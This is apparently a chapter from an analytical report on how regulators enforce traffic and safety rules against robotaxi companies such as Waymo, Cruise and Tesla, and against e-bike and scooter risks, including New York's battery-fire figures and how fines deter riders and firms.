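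In California, a citation for a moving violation had to go to a licensed person because it counted against that person's licence, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Parking tickets go to the car, so San Francisco could issue them all along. The city gave Waymo 8,309 between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, about 15 a day, and the company paid $957,008 in fines (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). By September 2025, Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California. At a million a month, the fines come to about five cents a trip, which gives the company little reason to park differently.

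### A ticket that the offender delivers

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes the procedure:

1. The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate and confirmation that the ADS was engaged.
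2. The officer leaves the notice in the car, where the registration and insurance papers are.
3. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as a clear danger to others.
4. The DMV may ask for video of the stop and for records of the car's speed, braking and steering.

The police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and it is unclear how they could check that the company has forwarded it. The company may be tempted to withhold it, as a motorist would be if he had to report his own speeding ticket, although a large company has more to fear from doing so. If the police sent a copy directly, the DMV would not have to rely on the company.

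The notice carries no set penalty. A human driver pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. With a driverless vehicle, the DMV reviews the incident and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem. Koopman, quoted in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), thinks a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large technology company, but a record of violations would help the DMV act on patterns. The parking fines support his first point. The second depends on the DMV using the record, and neither the number of notices nor the DMV's response to them appears to be public yet.

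Notices will also cover only the violations that officers see. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a month and breaks a traffic law once every 10,000 miles. If an officer sees one violation in 100, the DMV will receive four notices for 400 violations. The new rules make companies report their mileage, so the DMV can at least compare notices per mile between companies.

### Who answers for the driving elsewhere

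Arizona and Texas avoided California's problem by naming a responsible party in advance. A company that runs driverless cars in Arizona must acknowledge in writing that it may receive the citation if a car breaks traffic law. In Texas, the owner of the automated driving system has counted as the vehicle's operator for traffic law since 2017, whether or not anyone is on board. Officers in both states can therefore issue an ordinary ticket, but that ticket was designed to deter one person with one licence.

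A 2025 Texas law added a state authorisation for commercial driverless services, and officials can suspend or revoke it. To get the authorisation, a company certifies, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and comply with federal standards, so Texas relies on the company's word for both.

Under Britain's 2024 Act, a person in the car who could take over, the "user-in-charge", will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but will remain responsible for things such as insurance and seat belts. As the first chapter described, the authorised company will be responsible for the driving, and a licensed operator will have duties on journeys with no user-in-charge. On paper, this is the most complete of the four arrangements, but it is not yet in operation.

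### Tesla's certificate for the Cybercab

Unlike a U-turn, which can be seen from the street, a breach of a design standard may be visible only in the manufacturer's files. Under self-certification, the authority looks at those files after release, if at all. Tesla had been building the Cybercab since April when NHTSA announced on 4 September 2026 that it was examining the car's certificate, which the first chapter introduced.

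The grounds were that Tesla's car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which several federal standards assume a car has. On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order, a set of 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath.

The hardest request for Tesla concerns the brake standard, FMVSS 135, which states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA's position that its test procedures bind only the agency, described in the first chapter, is unlikely to help Tesla here, because the foot control is part of the requirement, not the test procedure. According to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), NHTSA had already said publicly that a manufacturer could not certify a car to this standard without a foot-operated brake.

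Other requests cover mirrors, the gear display and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them. Doing so might satisfy the standards on the day of certification, but federal law forbids manufacturers from making required safety equipment inoperative.

*Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (Axios, 2026) reports that Tesla says the Cybercab already complies with the rules and so does not need an exemption, which would limit production. Tesla has not publicly explained its reasoning. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, said he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply (Outlook Business, *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*).

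Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Rivers reported that the public version of Tesla's reply was one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel can accept that claim or require a public version. When UA.News published *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, the agency had not said that the Cybercab breaches any standard, and the only substantial public document was a 30-page guide for emergency crews.

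A company that answers NHTSA incompletely can be fined. The daily maximum is $27,874, and the total for connected violations cannot exceed roughly $139 million (Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*). If NHTSA treated the failure as a single violation, a month's delay would cost at most about $836,000, and reaching the cap would take more than 13 years. A company officer who signs a false answer risks prison, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

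A company can also avoid delay and production limits by not asking for an exemption. Zoox waited about 11 months for its exemption and accepted a limit on production. Tesla, which did not ask for one, had no wait and has no production limit while NHTSA examines its certificate. If NHTSA rejects the certificate, the usual remedy of a software update won't fix the problem, because it can't add a brake pedal.

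Tesla's point about the brake pedal is reasonable, since a car that never has a human driver gains little from one. NHTSA proposed in June to modernise the brake standard for such cars, but the change is unlikely before 2028, according to Primary Ignition. If a company may decide for itself which rules are out of date, the public has to rely on its judgment about the useful ones too.

### What Cruise showed the regulators

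On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then drove on to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video. According to the DMV, the video ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency.

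Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm it hired to investigate found that staff had intended to play the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and staff did not describe the dragging aloud. Even on this more favourable account, officials had to notice the dragging, the most important fact, for themselves in a video that was sometimes interrupted.

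The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The penalties came in 2024:

- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.
- Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report.
- It paid $112,500 in a settlement with California's utilities commission.

The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small amount for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits mattered far more. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service. A regulator that could only issue fines would have had much less influence over a company of this size.

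The DMV found out because another agency had seen more than it had. If Cruise had dealt with only one regulator, the missing seconds might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The 2026 rules strengthen the DMV's position a little. It can now send companies "Preliminary Information Notices", as the law firm Covington (2026) calls them, and failure to respond is itself a reason to act against a permit.

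### Crash reports that companies write

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Almost everything outsiders know about robotaxi crashes comes from these reports. They show, for example, that Waymo had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, and that its car was standing still in 82 of the 2026 crashes (Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026)).

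In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report an ADS crash that caused only property damage below about $1,000, or a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed away. The longer deadline does little harm if the reports are accurate. Dropping the smallest crashes does more harm because, as noted earlier, they are often the first sign of a fault.

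Crash-reporting deadlines are of little use if companies miss them. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA said it had found numerous crash reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem in its data collection and said it had fixed it. That may be true, but NHTSA could see the delay only because the reports eventually arrived. If a company never reports a crash, NHTSA has no comparable way to notice it unless the police, a victim or a journalist mentions it.

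Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report as confidential business information, including the software version, whether the car was within its ODD, and the written account of the crash. Tesla did this with the accounts of its first robotaxi crashes in 2025, while Waymo made its own public. Nobody could repeat the insurance institute's study of Waymo for a company that withholds these accounts, even if that company published its mileage. An account of a car reversing into a pole seems unlikely to help a competitor, though a software version might conceivably do so.

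California requires companies to send its DMV the same crash reports they send NHTSA under the federal order, and they must continue even if NHTSA abolishes that order. They must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to move it. Previously, the DMV heard about such cases only from the news and social media. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more.

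### Staff, time and software recalls

NHTSA has few people to check these reports, investigate faults and rewrite its standards. About a quarter of its staff left in 2025 as the Trump administration shrank the federal workforce, and the agency is now working on eight rule changes for automated vehicles. The document opening its Cybercab investigation lists one investigator and one reviewer, although others may well be helping. Checking whether a neural network recognises a stopped school bus also takes different skills from measuring a braking distance, and the companies NHTSA is investigating compete with it for experts who have those skills.

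Investigations can take so long that the service has stopped or the software has changed before they end. NHTSA closed an inquiry into sudden braking by Cruise's cars in August 2024, after a software recall. By then Cruise had not run a driverless service for ten months. NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, began in August 2021 and led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. Tesla updated the software many times during those 28 months.

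Most recalls of automated driving systems are now software updates. The company reports the defect, writes the correction and sends it to every car, often within days. NHTSA does not normally approve the new software before its release, so it learns whether the correction works from later crashes and complaints. In April 2024, four months after the Autopilot recall, the agency opened a second inquiry because cars with the update were still crashing. Waymo's recall for construction zones also did not solve the problem, as an earlier chapter described.

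Correcting the software worked better for Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in California in October 2021. Because of small rounding errors, the software had wrongly calculated that the car was out of position, and the automated driving system switched itself off less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Pony.ai fixed the code, and NHTSA accepted the fix for all three affected cars. An engineer could find that fault in the code and confirm that it was gone. When a car fails to recognise an unusual row of cones, there is no single faulty line to correct, so a company can believe it has fixed the problem when it has fixed only some cases.

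Companies reply that their fleets are easier to control than human drivers. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that California's regulators already oversee its vehicles closely. Each car records its surroundings and actions, and one company is responsible for all of them. A ticket may change one motorist's driving, often only briefly, while a successful software update changes thousands of cars overnight. After the San Bruno stop, for instance, Waymo could in principle have kept its whole fleet from repeating that U-turn.

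This is a strong argument, and police dealing with modified e-bikes have a harder job. But the recordings help a regulator only if the company hands them over complete, which Cruise did not do. Cars that run the same software also share its faults until someone corrects them. Human drivers cope badly with failed traffic lights too, but a shared software fault can stop many driverless cars at once.

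### State permits and federal design rules

The division between federal vehicle standards and state permits depends on federal law, which bars states from setting their own standard for anything a federal standard already covers. No federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so states can set conditions for driving, but only within their own borders.

State regulators have responded fastest. The California DMV banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026, after the construction-zone incident on Route 101 on 5 November and another the next day, when a Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Under its permit, Waymo must show that its corrections work before the ban is lifted, whereas the cars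 in the Cybercab examination keep running unless NHTSA can show that something is wrong.

Regulators are more likely to use a small sanction than one that closes a business. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It thought that too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area, speed or hours, or require a safety driver (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)).

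After the November order, Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Passengers and road crews in those cities benefited only because Waymo chose to apply the order there, and a company with less to lose could have kept driving.

Cities have even less say. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state utilities commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city, citing emergency calls about cars blocking traffic. The state decided on the permit, although the city had to deal with the stopped cars. Under the new rules, local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct the cars to leave within two minutes.

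The SELF DRIVE Act could change this division through pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Companies have a fair case for a single federal framework, because a robotaxi that crosses a state line may face different reporting duties and conditions even though the car and its software are the same. The extra work of meeting them is hardest on small developers.

A federal law would probably leave traffic law, registration and insurance to the states, but the November freeway ban would be harder to classify. It limits where cars may operate, which is a state matter, but the DMV imposed it because the software handles construction zones badly, which a company could call a matter of design. If courts agreed, California would have to wait for NHTSA to act. The DMV imposed the ban six days after the first incident, whereas NHTSA has been examining the Cybercab since 3 September,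 and its lawyers still have to decide how much of Tesla's answer the public may read.

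## What causes enforcement gaps, and what closes them?

Writers on law and regulation offer several explanations for why authorities fail to enforce rules. Each fits some of the cases in the last two chapters but not others, and a remedy aimed at the wrong cause will not close the gap.

### Slow rules and borderline devices

The "pacing problem" is the idea that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond. E-bike batteries look like a clear example. New York's fire marshals investigated 30 fires from e-bikes and similar devices in 2019 and 220 in 2022, according to the U.S. Fire Administration (2023). Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill for mandatory federal battery standards in March 2023, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 19 November 2026 (Bronx Times' *Federal e-bike battery safety bill advances after deadly fires in the Bronx*). As of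 30 November, it still needed the president's signature (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Federal lithium-ion battery safety standards bill one step closer to passage*, 2026). Once it becomes law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission has 180 days to issue a final rule.

Engineers had published a standard for hoverboard electrics by 2016. Most of the delay since then has been political, and a better understanding of batteries would not have shortened it much. The pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law, also doesn't explain why robotaxis drive past stopped school buses, since the rule against doing so is decades older than the cars. It explains more when an old rule depends on something the new technology lacks. For example, California police had to address a ticket to a licensed driver, and a robotaxi has none.

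Another explanation is that manufacturers design devices to fall just outside a regulated class. Lawmakers often want manufacturers to design to a limit, as Segway Ninebot does with the scooter it slows to 20 km/h for Germany. This becomes a problem when a small change, such as removing a saddle, frees the manufacturer from most of its duties, or when the buyer can undo the change at home.

### Nobody responsible, or checks in the wrong place

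Some rules fail because the authorities can't find anyone to hold responsible, as with a scooter without a number plate or an overseas seller with no local representative. But knowing who is responsible is not enough. San Bruno's police knew that Waymo owned the car in front of them, and California's regulators knew who ran Cruise.

Checks can also happen at the wrong point between the factory and the street. New York's fire department (FDNY) inspects bike shops for uncertified batteries. In 2025 it told the city council that it needed a federal law to stop dangerous batteries at the ports, because the city's rules are less effective when people can shop across the river (citymeetings.nyc's *FDNY's efforts to combat e-bike fires and lithium-ion battery issues* (2025)). This is the explanation that best fits light devices, because few companies import them and many people ride them.

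### Growing first and seeking permission later

Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, describe companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such companies operate in legal grey areas, try to become "too big to ban", and mobilise their users for political support. Their examples include Uber and Tesla. Tesla fought state laws that restricted it from selling its cars directly to buyers.

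Growing first and dealing with regulators later works only if the authorities are slow or reluctant to act. In 2018 Bird, Lime and Spin put rental scooters on San Francisco's streets before the city had a permit for them. The city ordered them off and gave its first permits to two other companies, Scoot and Skip. Cruise also had a large fleet, but it stopped driverless service once it lost its permits.

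Tesla can put more Cybercabs on the road each month that the federal examination continues, which makes a later ban harder to impose. That gives Tesla the advantage Pollman and Barry describe, whether or not the company planned it. Their theory does not fit sellers of overpowered e-bikes, who profit while the law goes unenforced and have little reason to want it changed.

### What a fine costs per trip

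A delivery rider on an illegal e-bike saves time on every trip but pays a fine only when police catch them. If the fine is $600 and the chance of being caught is 1 in 500 per trip, the expected fine is $1.20 per trip.

A 1 in 500 chance of being caught on a trip is high for someone who rides all day, because a rider who makes 5,000 trips a year would pay the fine ten times. If police catch the rider once a year instead, the chance is 1 in 5,000 and the expected fine falls to 12 cents a trip. In the earlier example, a faster bike saved about two minutes on a 3 km delivery, which is worth 50 cents to someone who earns $15 an hour, so the rider gains by using the illegal bike. To cancel that gain, lawmakers could raise the fine to $2,500, or police could catch the rider about four times a year at the present fine.

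The two measures are equal in this calculation, but criminologists have found that their effects differ in practice. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from reviews of the evidence that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first as a deterrent, its speed second and its severity last. One reason, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

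Durlauf and Nagin separate the effect of the likelihood of punishment from the effect of its severity by holding the product of the two constant. For a rider, a $60 fine with a 1-in-50 chance has the same expected cost, $1.20 per trip, as a $600 fine with a 1-in-500 chance. The research favours the smaller, likelier fine, although police would have to make ten times as many stops. Most of that research concerns crime and prison, so applying it to e-bikes involves some guesswork, but it seems reasonable because a rider who has never seen a police check probably doesn't calculate the odds at all.

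For companies that do calculate them, the size of the penalty matters when detection is already frequent. San Francisco's wardens ticketed Waymo's cars every day, but the fines cost the company only about five cents a trip.

### New York's battery law

A 2023 New York City law bans the sale, lease or rental of e-bikes and similar devices unless an accredited laboratory has certified their batteries and electrical systems. A 2024 law raised the penalties and let the city's fire department enforce the ban.

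| Year | Battery fires | Inside buildings | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 220 | 162 | 147 | 6 |
| 2023 (law enacted) | 268 | 178 | 150 | 18 |
| 2024 | 279 | 144 | 99 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | 167 | 51 | 1 |
| 2026, to 16 November | 423 | Slightly below 2025 | 70 | 9 |

The 2022 figures come from Bicycle Retailer and Industry News (2023), and the 2023 and 2024 figures come from FDNY's *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2024 and 2025, respectively). The 2025 totals come from Wuthmann's *FDNY data shows lithium-ion battery fires on track to surpass last year's* (2026), and the 2026 totals come from El Diario NY's *Nueva York registra un aumento de incendios por baterías de litio* (2026). The counts of fires inside buildings in the last two rows come from Streetsblog NYC's *City Must Bring Back Successful Lithium-Ion Battery-Swap* (2026).

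Deaths from e-bike fires in New York City fell from 18 in 2023 to one in 2025, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Deaths from NYC e-bike fires fell to one in 2025* linked this to the law. That organisation publishes the standards the law requires, although it also credited enforcement, a trade-in scheme and public education. Deaths are a poor measure because one fire can kill a whole family and 2023 was an unusually bad year. Injuries, which are more informative, fell by two thirds.

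Fires rose every year, although they should have fallen too if the law had worked mainly by removing dangerous batteries. By 2025, fires inside buildings were only 6% below their 2023 level. In London, which has no comparable law, e-bike and e-scooter fires rose 15%, from 179 in 2023 to 206 in 2025, according to the London Fire Brigade (2026). The increase in New York was 9%. That difference is too small to credit to the law, especially as the two cities count different things.

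New York's fires became less harmful, possibly because people changed where and how they kept their batteries. The FDNY (2025) attributed the fall in deaths to safety messages, inspections, outreach and a $1 million advertising campaign. It had been urging people to charge and store the devices outdoors where possible. These efforts coincided with the law, so the figures cannot separate their effects from the law's.

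The 2026 increase in fires shows a limit of any sales ban, which does not cover batteries that people already own. Fires were up 68% from the same period of 2025, and about 100 of them started in refuse trucks. Streetsblog NYC's *Everyone Should Be Furious* (2026) reports that experts think many batteries are reaching the end of their lives. Even a certified battery can become dangerous if its casing breaks, and people can still order uncertified batteries online.

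The nine deaths may also be an undercount. Streetsblog had counted five by mid-October, and a fire in the Bronx killed four more on 28 October, so the total cannot include the six people killed by a fire in Sunset Park, Brooklyn. BKReader's *NYC Council Seeks Answers as Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Increase* reports that investigators blamed a battery for the Sunset Park fire, while El Diario NY reported that they were still looking for the cause. If a battery was the cause, the year's total would be 15, close to the 2023 peak.

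The FDNY inspected shops 843 times in 2025, up from 467 in 2023, and now rarely finds uncertified batteries for sale. Because enforcement in shops has succeeded, the department-backed proposal to close a shop after two violations instead of three would increase the penalty where violations are already rare. A trade-in scheme dealt with batteries already in use, but it spent $2 million on about 400 delivery workers, or $5,000 each. At that price, reaching 10,000 workers would cost $50 million.

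### Rental permits

A city that licenses rental scooters can set speed limits, parking rules and a maximum number of scooters as permit conditions. The operator then does most of the enforcement, using software. It can cap a scooter's speed everywhere, lower the cap when satellite positioning places the scooter in a park, and refuse to end a ride outside a parking bay.

Enforcement through the app should deter bad parking better than police fines do. If the app charges $10 for bad parking and detects nine cases in ten, the expected cost to a rider who parks badly is $9, more than seven times the $1.20 expected from a $600 fine that police rarely impose. A speed cap needs no penalty because the rider cannot exceed it. But satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, so it may not distinguish a pavement from the cycle lane beside it.

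Good measurements of the results are scarce, and the Antwerp accident figures don't include the distances ridden. Paris ended its rental service in 2023 after a city vote, while private scooters stayed legal. Ending the service may have improved conditions on the pavements, but it also removed the only scooters whose speed the city could control through an operator.

These remedies depend on a rental company that owns the scooter, can change its software remotely, knows the rider from the account, and loses its business if the city withdraws the permit. A city with two operators can change the speed of 5,000 scooters by contacting both companies. Private scooters have no such operator, and neither do the e-bikes in 600,000 New South Wales households. Registration would identify the owners but would not give anyone control of the motors. Lawmakers could require a remote limiter in every new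 device, but owners already disable simpler limiters, and devices already sold would not have one.

### Marketplaces and delivery platforms

For private devices, regulators can instead focus on the few companies that many sales or riders depend on. Online marketplaces are an obvious choice, and some have removed illegal listings after officials in Britain and California intervened. But a seller can list the same product again. Without sales or injury figures from before and after, nobody can say how much the removals achieved.

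Liability would give a marketplace a reason to check products before anyone complains. Suppose one uncertified battery in 10,000 starts a fire that causes $2 million of harm. A marketplace liable for that harm would face an expected cost of $200 per battery, probably more than the buyer saves by choosing an uncertified one. It would have to demand certificates, raise the price or stop selling the battery. Victims now bear that cost themselves because they can rarely recover anything from a small seller overseas.

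Delivery platforms could ask riders at sign-up for proof that their bikes are certified. Their apps also record when a rider collects and delivers each order, which is enough to identify someone who averages 35 km/h. But platforms benefit from fast deliveries, and requiring them to police riders could lead to suspended accounts without making bikes safer. Requiring them to help pay for compliant bikes would put some of the cost on the companies that benefit from the speed.

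### Permits that widen in stages

A staged permit limits a robotaxi company to a small fleet or area at first, then lets it expand as evidence accumulates. If 100 cars each drive 300 miles a day, they cover 3.9 million miles in 130 days. Human drivers would cause about three reported injuries over that distance. A fleet ten times as dangerous would cause about 30, a clear difference, and the expected number of deaths would be about 0.4. If the company had started with 2,500 equally dangerous cars, they would be expected to cause about 750 injuries and 11 deaths in the same 130 days.

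A small first stage of deployment reveals little about deaths, because measuring the death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. It does limit the harm if the safety case is badly wrong, and it stops a company from becoming too big to ban before anyone has seen its record. California's motorway ban on Waymo suggests that regulators will narrow a permit quickly. They are weaker at controlling when it widens again, because a company may expand before anyone knows whether a repair has worked. A permit should therefore state beforehand which results will allow the next stage and which will reverse it.

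### Cost, surveillance and large firms

Safety rules can block safer alternatives. Baruch Herzfeld, whose company Popwheels swaps batteries for delivery workers, told Streetsblog that approval for a battery cabinet takes a year and a half in New York and two weeks in Philadelphia. He would benefit from faster approval, but New York also began requiring a certificate for outdoor cabinets before companies could get one. This slows a service that could keep batteries out of flats.

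Surveillance is a more serious objection to remote control. A record of rental trips can reveal where someone lives, worships or sees a doctor. Cities can reduce the risk by collecting only totals and violations, and a scooter can store a map of slow zones and limit its speed there without reporting its position. Requiring private owners to transmit their location would be much harder to justify, because most of the people tracked would be obeying the law.

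Permits and certificates also favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more vehicles. A $100,000 application costs $20 per scooter for an operator with 5,000 scooters and $2,000 per scooter for one with 50. Cities can scale their fees to the size of the fleet, and a staged permit lets a small developer start without paying for thousands of cars. But a robotaxi company still needs a complete safety case for its first 100 cars, which costs nearly as much as one for 10,000.
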